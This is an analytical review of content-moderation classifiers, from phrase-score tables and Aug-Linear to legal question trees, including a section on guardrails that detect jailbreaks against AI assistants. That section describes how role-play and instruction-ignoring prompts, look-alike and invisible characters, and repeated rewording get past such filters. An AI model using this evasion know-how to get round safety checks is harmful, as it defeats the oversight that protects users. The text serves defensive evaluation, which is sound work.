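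A linear model has also done well on these removals. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used nine of the same communities, split into one group for humour and one for longer writing. A linear model based on short runs of characters reached an AUC of 0.76 on humour and 0.81 on longer writing. An eight-billion-parameter language model trained on the same task reached 0.82 and 0.89.

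Spangher and colleagues built the linear model to look for flaws in their data, and it revealed one that probably affects Kim and colleagues' results too. In the first version of the data, the kept comments from each community came from a few days at most, while the removed ones covered eleven months, so a model could predict the label from words linked to particular news events. Once the kept comments covered the same months, the linear model's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.76 on one group and from 0.83 to 0.81 on the other. Kim and colleagues' kept comments come from only two months, so date-related words probably gave their trained classifiers some advantage over ChatGPT and Llama Guard 2. A drop of a few points would reduce the windows' lead over ChatGPT but not eliminate it.

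Some of the labels may also come from AutoModerator, a bot that many communities use to remove comments according to a word list that the moderators write. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded the bot's replies, but the comments it had removed stayed in the data. A table of phrase scores might therefore do well partly because it reproduces these lists. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) explains that the data don't include reasons for the removals, so nobody can tell how many were the bot's.

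The study also doesn't show that a current language model can write a good table. The scores came from past removals, and Llama 3 only helped choose which phrases to print. Spangher and colleagues came closer to testing this, using programs that a language model wrote to check named criteria. Their AUC was only 0.56 on the humour communities and 0.55 on the others, about 20 points or more below the linear model. But the programs were general checks of text quality, and the team did not run its full search for criteria on these tasks. A language model asked to write word lists for a particular forum might do better. On this evidence, a platform with past decisions should let a simple program learn the weights from them.

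### Norms that the official rules leave out

The printed table is more useful as a description of how communities moderate. In r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss a game based on American football results, "should I use" strongly predicts removal. The phrase is ordinary in most communities, but here it introduces questions about which player to pick. The official rules forbid separate threads about a member's own team, and Kim and colleagues infer that these comments broke that rule. They could not check because the data do not show which thread a comment was in.

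In r/politics, "Russian" scores 0.96, against an average of 0.56 across communities. Kim and colleagues explain that users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. A rule such as "Be civil" covers that accusation without mentioning it. The score may also partly reflect when the comments were collected. The kept comments end in November 2016, and news about Russian interference in the American election continued through the following winter, when only removed comments were collected. Timing is less likely to explain the score for "should I use", because the kept comments come from the middle of the football season, when such questions should be common.

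The team also picked out communities where BERT did much better than ChatGPT. The table gives F1 scores for five of them, each tested on only 100 comments.

| Community | ChatGPT, with name | ChatGPT, with rules | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| r/DIY | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| r/churning | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

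ChatGPT did better with the official rules in all five communities, but still did much worse than BERT. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which an outsider would not expect from the "Be civil" rule or the ban on low-quality comments. "Utah" and "San Francisco" also scored high there, probably because the moderators were strict about off-topic discussion.

Adding the rules made ChatGPT slightly worse on average across all 97 communities. Kim and colleagues suggest that it already recognises the most common violations, such as incivility and spam, and cannot infer local criteria from the official wording. But the task also changed, from predicting whether moderators would remove the comment when ChatGPT had only the community's name to deciding whether the rules prohibited the comment when it had the rules. The team also fetched the rules through Reddit's API,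 which supplies current rules, so ChatGPT may have applied some that did not exist in 2016.

A single table for the whole site is less accurate because communities differ. When the team trained one network on the combined data from 60 communities, the AUC of the three-word windows fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and BERT's fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Part of the drop may come from testing these networks on all 97 communities, some of which were not in the training data. Some communities allow what most of Reddit forbids, such as vulgar or sexualised comments, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that some groups of communities are stricter than most and remove comments that only say thanks.

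A table learned from removals can also reproduce removal habits that a platform would not want to enforce. The word "mod", short for moderator, had an average score of 0.68 and scored above 0.9 in twelve communities. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mention a "mod" without criticism, and 16 of 60 community networks flagged all 50.

In 16% of communities, more than 90% of the comments in the data that mention "mod" were removed. The data contain equal numbers of removed and kept comments, so this overstates the real share. If 5% of all comments were removed, 90% would fall to about a third, which is still high for an innocent word. A moderator could set the word's entry to zero in a real table, but the network has no single entry to change.

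### Phrase weights from a language model's embeddings

A table learned from labels has no score for a phrase that never occurred in training. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with Aug-Linear, originally called Aug-GAM. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a weight learned for one phrase can carry over to another.

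Aug-Linear first has BERT, already trained on the task, produce an embedding φ(x) for each phrase x separately. It then learns a single list of weights w for all phrases, along with a constant β:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{violation})}{1-P(\text{violation})} = \beta + \sum_i w\cdot\varphi(x_i)$$

The product w·φ(x) is fixed for each phrase, so a program can calculate it once and store it. Classifying a text then only requires looking up the stored values and adding them.

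BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let w be (2, −1) and β be −1.0.

| Word | Embedding | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clown | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.6 − 0.1 | +1.5 |
| you | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 − 0.2 | +0.4 |
| recipe | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.4 − 0.2 | −0.6 |
| salt | (0.0, 0.2) | 0.0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |

If all other words have a weight of zero, "You clown, this recipe needs salt" scores 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.0 = 0.1, just above zero, so the forum removes it. If "muppet" never appeared in training but has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), close to that of "clown", its weight is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the forum would also remove the comment with "muppet" in place of "clown". An ordinary linear model would give "muppet" a weight of zero and leave the comment up.

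Singh and colleagues tested how well Aug-Linear classifies the tone of financial news and film reviews and the emotion in tweets. The ordinary linear model in the table uses word and phrase frequencies.

| Accuracy in % | Ordinary linear model | Aug-Linear | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 84.9 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.9 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
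| Tweets | 89.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 83.4 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

Aug-Linear closed almost half of the gap between the ordinary linear model and BERT. Using it for the half of the texts on which it was most confident, and BERT for the rest, lowered accuracy by only about half a point compared with BERT alone. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the largest model compared was GPT-3. None of the tasks involved moderation or people trying to evade a filter.

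The weights are also easier to trust than an ordinary model's. On film reviews, their rank correlation with people's ratings of the same phrases was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary model's weights. A moderator can check every phrase in one disputed comment but can't read the whole table, because a table of three-word phrases can have more than 100,000 entries.

The same study included Aug-Tree, a decision tree that splits texts by keyword. For each keyword, such as "dull", GPT-3 suggested up to 100 similar phrases, such as "dreary" and "lackluster", and a program discarded those that made the split worse on the training data. Aug-Tree was less accurate than Aug-Linear, but its word lists are shorter and easier to read.

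### What a sum of phrase scores must miss

Adding up phrase scores discards the order of the phrases. Suppose Sam is a television cook who does not belong to the cooking forum, which forbids insults only against members. Compare these two comments:

- "Sam is such a clown at times and you are such a star at times"
- "Sam is such a star at times and you are such a clown at times"

The forum should allow the first comment and remove the second, but both contain the same thirteen three-word windows in a different order. Any classifier that adds or averages scores for those windows must give both comments the same overall score, and more training data cannot change that.

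Longer phrases help in some cases. Aug-Linear learned a positive weight for "not bad", although "not" and "bad" are both negative. But in "I would never call you a clown", "never" and "clown" are too far apart to fit in a three-word window. A five-word window would include both, but most phrases that long are rare. Even among the three-word phrases in the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 93% occurred only once.

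Word scores don't show whether an insult is inside quotation marks. If a forum gave quotation marks a negative weight so that members could quote an insult without having their comment removed, the weight would lower the score of the whole comment. A member could then quote a line from the recipe and insult someone freely. A regular expression can check whether the insult is inside the quotation marks because it can specify the order of words and punctuation.

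How much the wider context matters depends on the violations. On the Reddit removals, the phrase-scoring network's AUC was 0.89 when it scored a comment in two parts and 0.83 when it averaged three-word windows. This difference of about 0.06 is smaller than the examples might suggest, probably because many removed comments contain words that are rare in kept ones. The difference would be larger on a forum whose members had learned which words to avoid.

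Even the whole comment may not be enough to judge it by. "You would know" can be a compliment or an insult, depending on the comment it answers. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) criticises most datasets of abusive language for assuming that comments can be judged out of context. Kim and colleagues' data lack this context too, so BERT, ChatGPT and Llama Guard 2 also had to judge replies without the comments they answered.

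## Word-based classifiers on unfamiliar and disguised prompts

Kim and colleagues tested their word scores on comments from the same communities that supplied the training data. In practice, moderators also see texts from new sources and texts respelled or reworded to get past a filter. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested classifiers that need little computing power on both kinds of text. They used a mix of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI assistant do something its developer trained it to refuse.

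Reportedly, classifiers based on word frequencies nearly match fine-tuned language models on familiar prompts, fail on unfamiliar ones, and easily beat two of the three language models when the spelling is altered. The first result is solid. The other two depend heavily on each classifier's training data, and the third would probably reverse if the classifiers had equal training.

### The classifiers and the three tests

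The team collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks. No language model helped to build the word-based classifiers, which learned from these labels alone. Each starts by counting the words and word pairs in a prompt, and scales a count up if few other prompts contain the word. The simplest classifier is a linear model, which adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times \text{count}_i \times \text{rarity}_i$$

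A fixed curve then turns the score into a probability. The table has about 15,000 entries, too many to read in full, but the classifier is transparent because a person can list the words with the largest weights and calculate the verdict on any single prompt by hand. A second linear model uses runs of three to five characters, and a third uses both words and character runs. Their verdicts are just as easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because many entries are fragments of words.

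The other two word-based classifiers, LightGBM and the random forest, are not transparent, because a person can follow one decision tree but not the combined effect of hundreds. LightGBM adds up the outputs of up to 2,000 trees, each with up to 127 end points, and the random forest combines 300 trees.

Majhi and colleagues compared these five with three language models they had further trained as classifiers: DeBERTa, Gemma 2 (two billion weights) and Mamba (130 million). In the first test, all nine sources supplied both training and test prompts. In the second, four sources supplied the training prompts and the other five supplied the test prompts. In the third, a program altered the prompts from the first test at random, including the harmless ones, using look-alike characters, typing errors and invisible characters. The table gives the F1 scores.

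| Classifier | Familiar sources | Unseen sources | Altered spelling | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | $0.17 |
| Linear model, characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 0.933 | – |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | $2.77 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 | – |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | $13.54 |
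| Mamba | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | $6.80 |
| Flagging every prompt | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 | – |

### Familiar sources

On familiar sources, LightGBM scores within a point of Gemma 2 at about a fifth of the cost. The linear word model, which a person can read, also scores within a point, at an eightieth of the cost. The team timed prompts one at a time, which overstates the language models' cost on a busy service, where a graphics processor can handle many prompts together.

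These scores overstate how well the classifiers would work in practice. The team removed exact duplicates, but people often write jailbreaks by putting different requests into the same template, so a test prompt may differ from a training prompt by only one sentence. The mix of attacks and harmless prompts also inflates the scores. The linear model flagged about 3% of the harmless prompts, so if only 1% of prompts were attacks, three in four of its flags would be false alarms, and Gemma 2 would do little better.

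A linear model can recognise familiar jailbreaks from a short list of words. When the team trained another linear model on just 100 well-chosen words and word pairs, which fit on one page, it scored 0.896. With ten, it scored 0.784. On toxic comments, the same method scored only 0.508 with 100 entries and 0.510 with 20,000.

The team also trained the classifiers on large collections of hate speech and toxic comments, which are closer to what a platform moderates. On hate speech, F1 was 0.838 for the best linear model, 0.872 for LightGBM and 0.915 for Gemma 2. On toxic comments, the linear model and Gemma 2 both scored 0.60 but made opposite mistakes.

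| Toxic comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, words and characters | 77% | 50% | 0.603 |
| DeBERTa | 44% | 93% | 0.598 |
| Gemma 2 | 44% | 93% | 0.600 |

The linear model flagged too few comments and the language models flagged too many, so a fair comparison would need equal false-positive rates. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.94 for the linear model and 0.97 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 is slightly better on comments from the same collections that supplied 1.5 million training examples.

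### Unseen sources

All the word-based classifiers scored below 0.43 on unseen sources, where the attacks were of a different kind. Many of the training prompts were attempts to make the assistant play a role or ignore its instructions, while the unseen sources mostly contain harmful requests stated directly. A linear model trained on the first kind gives high weights to role-play vocabulary and little or no weight to the words of the requests themselves.

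F1 is a poor measure on this test because 3,196 of the 3,296 prompts are attacks. Flagging every prompt scores 0.985, higher than any classifier in the table. False alarms on the 100 harmless prompts barely affect the score, so F1 mostly measures how readily a classifier flags. Recall and false alarms are more informative, and readers can calculate the false alarms from the published precision and recall. The table also includes WildGuard, which the team tested without further training.

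| Classifier | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, words | 27% | 7 |
| LightGBM | 26% | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 48% | 19 |
| Gemma 2 | 67% | 21 |
| WildGuard | 83% | 40 |
| Mamba | 98% | 42 |

The language models caught far more attacks, but they also flagged far more harmless prompts. Gemma 2 flagged attacks about three times as often as harmless prompts, and LightGBM about nine times as often. If 1% of prompts were attacks, about 8% of LightGBM's flags would be correct, compared with 3% of Gemma 2's. These estimates are rough because all 100 harmless prompts come from one source. Even so, the word-based classifiers' low F1 is partly due to their flagging thresholds.

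Mamba's training prompts probably included the five "unseen" sources, because Majhi and colleagues used a single version of Mamba throughout, whereas they trained separate versions of the word-based classifiers for the first two tests. This would explain Mamba's result more simply than the team's suggestion that it recognises the intent behind an attack. Other classifiers improve just as dramatically when they are trained on those sources. After training on all nine sources, DeBERTa scored 0.969 on the "unseen" test, Gemma 2 scored 0.997 and a LightGBM scored 0.991, but many of the test prompts were then in the training data. On sources that were new to them, a word-based classifier missed about three quarters of the attacks, and a fine-tuned language model missed between a third and a half.

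The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored exactly zero on all three tests. The team argues that the model correctly answered "safe" because its safety categories cover harmful content, not the tricks used in jailbreaks. That might explain the score on the role-play prompts, but it cannot explain the score on the unseen sources, which include HarmBench, where Llama Guard 4 did well in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison. A fault in the set-up seems more likely.

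### The same question with few attacks

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at IBM, but with far fewer attacks than other prompts. Only 376 of the 10,703 prompts in their unseen test were attacks. They compared 15 guardrails, including a random forest that used single words. The table shows results on the unseen test, with false alarms again worked out from precision and recall.

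| Guardrail | Attacks caught, of 376 | False alarms, of 10,327 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, single words | 149 | 2 | 0.565 |
| BERT | 281 | 316 | 0.578 |
| DeBERTa | 342 | 300 | 0.672 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 187 | 226 | 0.474 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (IBM) | 355 | 537 | 0.560 |

IBM's team trained the first three models itself, so the sources are certain to have been new only to those three. The forest caught 40% of the attacks, down from 62% on familiar sources, but almost never flagged a harmless prompt. Llama Guard 2 caught only 38 more attacks than the forest and raised 224 more false alarms. The forest's AUC was 0.951, which means it usually scored attacks higher than harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks.

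In both studies, word-based classifiers missed most attacks from new sources, though IBM found that their flags can remain reliable. Like RuleChef's rules, such a classifier could remove clear cases but could not serve as the only filter. IBM's random forest isn't transparent, and IBM did not test a linear model on the same words. In Majhi and colleagues' unseen test, the linear model caught more than four times as many attacks as the random forest.

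### Confident misses

Majhi and colleagues also built GuardChain, which blocks a prompt if LightGBM's probability of an attack is above 0.65, allows it if the probability is below 0.35, and otherwise sends it to a language model, Mamba. This works only if the prompts LightGBM would misclassify fall between those two thresholds.

The team reports that LightGBM confidently passed 72% of the attacks from unseen sources as harmless. That figure is too high because it counts all 2,307 attacks that LightGBM missed, including 397 that GuardChain sent on to Mamba, which caught them. LightGBM therefore confidently missed at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%. Mamba raised recall only from 28% to 40%, although it would have flagged nearly all of the attacks if it had received them.

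The cooking forum shows why this kind of classifier can be confident when it should be unsure. With the weights from the Aug-Linear example, "You clown, this recipe needs salt" scores 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 52%. Under GuardChain's limits, the comment would go to the language model. If "turnip" replaces "clown" and has a weight of zero because it never appeared in training, as it would in an ordinary linear model, the score falls to −1.4 and the probability to 20%. The comment then stays up without being checked by the language model. The score doesn't reflect that the most important word is unknown, because it depends only on the known words, which are typical of an ordinary comment about a recipe.

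When the classifier is unsure about a harmful text, the platform can catch it with one call to a language model or one minute of a reviewer's time. But a harmful text that the classifier passes with confidence gets no further check. A team that reviews only doubtful cases will never see these misses, and may take a short review queue as a sign that the classifier is working well. To find them, the platform has to check a random sample of the texts that the classifier passed with confidence, most of which will be harmless.

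Sending more texts on helps somewhat. When the team widened the doubtful range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, F1 on unseen sources rose from 0.478 to 0.573. The team also suggests checking for words missing from the table, which is easy with a linear model because a program can count them before adding up the weights. A rule could then send on any comment whose main words have no weight. The team did not test such a rule, and new names and slang would also trigger it.

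Language models make confident mistakes as well. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four current models to classify hate speech and state their confidence. MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong verdicts. Stated confidence predicted correctness much better for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash. A platform would have to test how well each model's confidence predicts correctness before using it to decide what people review.

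Before LightGBM, GuardChain also runs a keyword filter made of regular expressions for typical attack phrases. The filter settled 18% of the familiar prompts, 4.5% of the altered ones and only one of the 3,296 prompts from unseen sources. Even on familiar prompts, adding it lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, or roughly three times as many errors, presumably because harmless prompts contained the same phrases.

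### Altered spelling

LightGBM's F1 of 0.948 on altered prompts, 26 points above Gemma 2's, may not show that word-based classifiers are hard to evade. According to the study's description of the test, every classifier was trained on unaltered prompts. This conflicts with the detailed results for the word-based classifiers, which list a separate training run on 27,641 altered prompts for the linear models and a separate threshold for LightGBM. Elsewhere in the study, a LightGBM trained on unaltered prompts has an F1 of only 0.35 on the altered ones, with a recall of about 21%. The linear word model scores 0.49, even with Mamba deciding 6% of the cases.

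DeBERTa and Gemma 2, by contrast, seem to have been trained only on unaltered prompts. If so, the fair comparison is between LightGBM's 0.35 and Gemma 2's 0.69, which is much higher. Mamba was trained on altered prompts and scored 0.927, about the same as the word-based classifiers trained on them.

A word model without such training gives no weight to an altered word, like "turnip" in the earlier example. Training adds entries for common altered forms to the model's table of known words. The character-based linear model lost less than the word-based one (2.6 points against 5.4), because changing one letter of a long word leaves some of its fragments intact.

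Long prompts also help the classifier. Under the team's settings, a word with two replaceable letters has about a 42% chance of staying unchanged, so a jailbreak of several hundred words still contains many intact clues, while a short insult may contain only one. Word-based classifiers would therefore probably lose more accuracy on disguised forum comments than on disguised jailbreaks.

Altered spelling also makes language-model moderators perform worse, because it breaks familiar words into unusual tokens. Without further training, F1 fell from 0.709 to 0.628 for WildGuard, from 0.757 to 0.527 for Granite Guardian, and from 0.703 to 0.085 for PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta. All three scored lower on this test than a classifier that flags every prompt would.

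A platform can undo some disguises before classification with a short program that deletes invisible characters and converts look-alike symbols back to letters. Both steps are easy to inspect. The third test was harder than real use in one way, because it disguised harmless prompts too. Few innocent writers hide invisible characters inside words, so on a real platform the disguise itself would be a warning sign. The test was easier in another way, because it altered prompts at random, while a person trying to evade a filter can keep changing a message until it gets through, perhaps with the filter's published rules at hand.

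Correcting spelling doesn't help when someone chooses different words. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) replaced words with near-equivalents chosen to mislead a particular neural network. This succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the network and the dataset.

### Changes of meaning

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests changes of spelling separately from changes of meaning. Its 29 tests each cover one skill and are based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The 3,728 texts are short, and their labels are unusually clear because at least four of five annotators agreed with each label. Most of the texts come from templates with a gap for the name of one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people.

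The table shows which error a plain sum of word scores would tend to make on the tests that matter most here. It also gives the error rates of Llama 3, an older language model, from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

| Change | Texts | Correct verdict | Word scores would tend to | Llama 3's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling (five tests) | 760 | hateful | miss it | at most 8% |
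| Negated hate | 133 | not hateful | flag it | 37% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | not hateful | flag it | 94% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | not hateful | flag it | 80% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | not hateful | flag it | 71% |
| Implied hostility | 140 | hateful | miss it | under 6% |

Counter-speech means replies that condemn hateful remarks. On the cooking forum, "Stop calling people clowns" is counter-speech, "Nobody here is a clown" is a negated insult, and "Some people should stay out of kitchens" is implied hostility. A classifier that looks for "clown" wrongly flags the first two and misses the third. More training on altered spelling would not help with any of them.

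Llama 3 handled spelling well but meaning badly, and it made the same mistakes on counter-speech and reclaimed slurs that a word list would make. The older models that Röttger and colleagues tested had the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, negation, dialect and implied hate among the things commercial moderation services get wrong. It also lists the reverse mistake of treating a hateful comment as counter-speech.

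Current models have closed most of this gap. Wang and Song's four models averaged between 95% and 97% accuracy across the hateful and harmless texts of HateCheck, and GPT-6 Sol did similarly well in the hate-speech test of decision models. MiniMax, the weakest of the four, flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to condemn it, an error rate of 16% compared with 94% for Llama 3. All four models were wrong on the same 26 texts, and 24 of these were abuse aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck's definition does not protect. The models applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, so these 24 errors reflect a difference in policy more than a failure to understand the text.

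Classifiers trained on real comments can do very badly on HateCheck. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small neural network, on comments from social networks, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.273, compared with 0.238 for calling every text harmless. A difference in definitions may be part of the cause, but calling nearly all unfamiliar text harmless is the same kind of mistake that LightGBM makes on unseen jailbreaks.

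A few well-chosen rules could handle some of these cases better than word scores. A rule list like the cooking forum's, which allows any text containing quotation marks, would probably get most of the 173 quoting texts right, perhaps more than MiniMax did. However, abusive users could easily exploit that rule, and testing on HateCheck would not show this. Negation is harder, since a rule that allows texts containing "not" or "nobody" would also allow insults that contain those words. To catch implied hostility, moderators would have to think of each phrase in advance.

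Rules have an advantage in consistency. Wang and Song compared 421 HateCheck templates that differ only in the group they name. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek. The models' explanations tended to describe the statements about women as personal dislike. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly reduce the difference. A keyword program that keeps all seven groups in one list and uses that list in every rule would treat the templates the same whichever group they name. A linear model trained on labelled posts could learn a lower weight for "women" than for "Muslims", but a moderator could find and change both weights in its table.

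## Readable rules and linear models fed by a neural network

A keyword program misses "Some people should stay out of kitchens" because the sentence contains no hostile words, but a neural network can often recognise it as hostile. Several teams have therefore used a network to judge particular aspects of each text, then combined its judgments into a verdict with readable rules or a linear model.

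How much a person can check depends on what the network outputs. If the output is "yes" to the question "Does this post call for violence?", anyone can read the post and agree or disagree. A score of 0.7 for "condescending" is harder to check. If the output shows only that internal feature 4,021 was active, reading the post may not help.

### A criminal statute as a tree of questions

The tree that von Cossel presents for the German provision on incitement to hatred ends in six yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers separately. Take a mild post: "Swabians have ruined Berlin with their overpriced bakeries. Stay at home!" Swabians come from south-western Germany. A careful reader would probably answer like this:

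| Part of the offence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking action | Does the post incite hatred? | no |
| Attacking action | Does it call for violent or arbitrary measures? | no |
| Protected target | Is the target a national, racial, religious or ethnic group? | no |
| Protected target | Is the target a section of the population? | yes |
| Protected target | Is the target a person attacked for belonging to such a group? | no |
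| Public peace | Is the post suited to disturb the public peace? | no |

The post has a protected target, because one "yes" is enough for that part. It has no attacking action, because both answers for that part are "no". A post is unlawful only if it has all three parts, so this one is lawful.

Under this logic, the verdict would not change if the language model wrongly answered that the post incites hatred, because the answer about the public peace would still be "no". But if a post were a real offence, a single wrong "no" about the public peace would miss the offence. If a model judged each of the three conditions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would recognise 73% of offences (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It would wrongly flag 8% of lawful posts that meet two of the three conditions and 0.1% of those that meet none.

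The tree used in the tests has slightly finer questions. A legal researcher who did not specialise in this provision built it. Each question has a short note based on court decisions and the commentaries that German judges consult. Drafting took about three hours, and refining the tree on some 50 practice cases took another four or five.

The main test used 868 German social-media posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. The published figures imply that about 9% (some 78 posts) were punishable. Von Cossel compared the tree with two ordinary prompts. The short prompt names the provision and asks whether the post is punishable. The long prompt adds the statute, definitions of its terms and the logic that connects them, and tells the model to work through them in order. The model still writes the verdict itself, so the verdict may not follow from the steps. The table gives precision, then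 recall.

| Language model | Question tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

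With Mistral Large, the tree caught as many offences as the short prompt, and false alarms fell from about 130 to 11. If only 1% of posts were punishable, about 38% of the tree's flags would be correct, compared with 5% for the short prompt. The prompts led the models to flag posts that were offensive but not punishable under this provision. Most of them flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection covers.

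This is one of the few tests in which a design with readable logic clearly beats a language model working alone, and it uses real posts and a written standard. But the comparison favours the tree because the dataset was labelled in much the same way. Annotators answered questions about 15 separate legal elements, and fixed logic turned their answers into labels. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind the method. When Paschalides and colleagues used a fixed rule to combine separate answers about hate speech, the results got worse more often than they got better. Separate questions may help more with a criminal statute because it is much narrower than the everyday idea of hate speech.

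Precision was lower on a further sample of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine offences and raised five false alarms. With the long prompt, it found all nine and raised 22 false alarms. Nine offences are too few to rank the models reliably, but the difference in false alarms is large.

### Why the choice of model still mattered

The same tree and notes gave a recall of 91% with DeepSeek V3 and 14% with GPT-5 mini. On the expert's sample, GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, and did so wrongly. A model that nearly always answers "no" to one necessary question will miss nearly every offence, even if its other answers are all correct. These differences were not visible with the ordinary prompts, because almost every model flagged too much with them.

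Von Cossel suggests that general-purpose models gain more from the tree than models trained to reason at length, which may do worse under tight instructions. The results fit this only loosely, because o1, a reasoning model, came close to GPT-4o, and the general-purpose DeepSeek V3 had the lowest precision. All six models are now old, so their order matters less than the size of the gaps. A platform that changes its language model has to test the whole tree again, even if the rules stay the same.

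A reviewer who doubts an answer can read the note behind it and overrule the answer. If a court redefines "public peace", an expert can edit the one note that covers the term. A mistake in the tree itself, such as a missing alternative, affects every post, but anyone who knows the law can see it.

Wrong "no" answers are easier to overlook, because the posts stay up and there is no flag for anyone to complain about. With the tree, a platform can look for these errors by listing the posts that failed exactly one condition and having people check a sample, which a single verdict from Llama Guard does not allow. The platform could also replace the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, which von Cossel proposes as future work, so that one doubtful "no" would not decide a case by itself.

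### Rules that a language model drafts from the law

A trained lawyer needed a working day to write the tree for part of one statute. Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*, gave this job to language models too. Their prototype moderates a Discord chat room where children from different countries may meet. When someone from a new place writes a message, one model lists the laws that apply there, and GPT-4o then turns them into rules in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language.

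Each rule names a type of content, a place and a legal basis. Some rules require two types together. One California rule, for instance, makes a symbolic threat illegal only if it uses an extremist symbol. At run time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite assigns each message labels from a fixed list of 54, and the logic program checks those labels against the rules. If a rule matches, the system deletes the message and posts a notice that cites the law.

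The team tested the system on 158 posts from the same source as von Cossel's data, of which 24 were punishable and 134 were toxic but lawful. They added 134 harmless messages by teenagers.

| Posts | Number | Flagged as illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Punishable | 24 | 24 |
| Toxic but lawful | 134 | 134 |
| Harmless | 134 | 10 |

Recall was 100%, but precision was 14%. The system treated every toxic post as a crime, so on this test its legal rules added nothing beyond a simple toxicity detector.

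Fillies and colleagues suspect that language models have learned to treat lawful but toxic statements as violations, and they consider some excess caution right for a service used by children. The list of labels probably also contributes. It includes "ethnicity", "incitement" and "call for violence", but nothing that corresponds to "suited to disturb the public peace", so rules built on the network's labels cannot apply that condition. In von Cossel's tree, that question can clear a post that is otherwise an attack on a protected group.

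The rules are easy to audit, at least in principle. GPT-4o made no syntax errors, and every rule cites a legal basis that a lawyer could look up. But the team did not check whether each rule states the law correctly. A wrong rule would produce a notice with a precise citation, which users might find more convincing than the label "unsafe" alone.

### Adjectives as concepts

Most platform policies are less precise than a criminal statute, and moderators may not agree on a list of necessary conditions, but a concept bottleneck does not need such a list. The system in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* scores each comment on a long list of adjectives chosen by social scientists, such as "insulting", "prejudiced" and "conciliatory". It asks the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes the comment, then adds up the probabilities that the answer starts with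 "Yes", "yes" or a similar token. Because the system doesn't sample a written answer, the same prompt always gives the same score.

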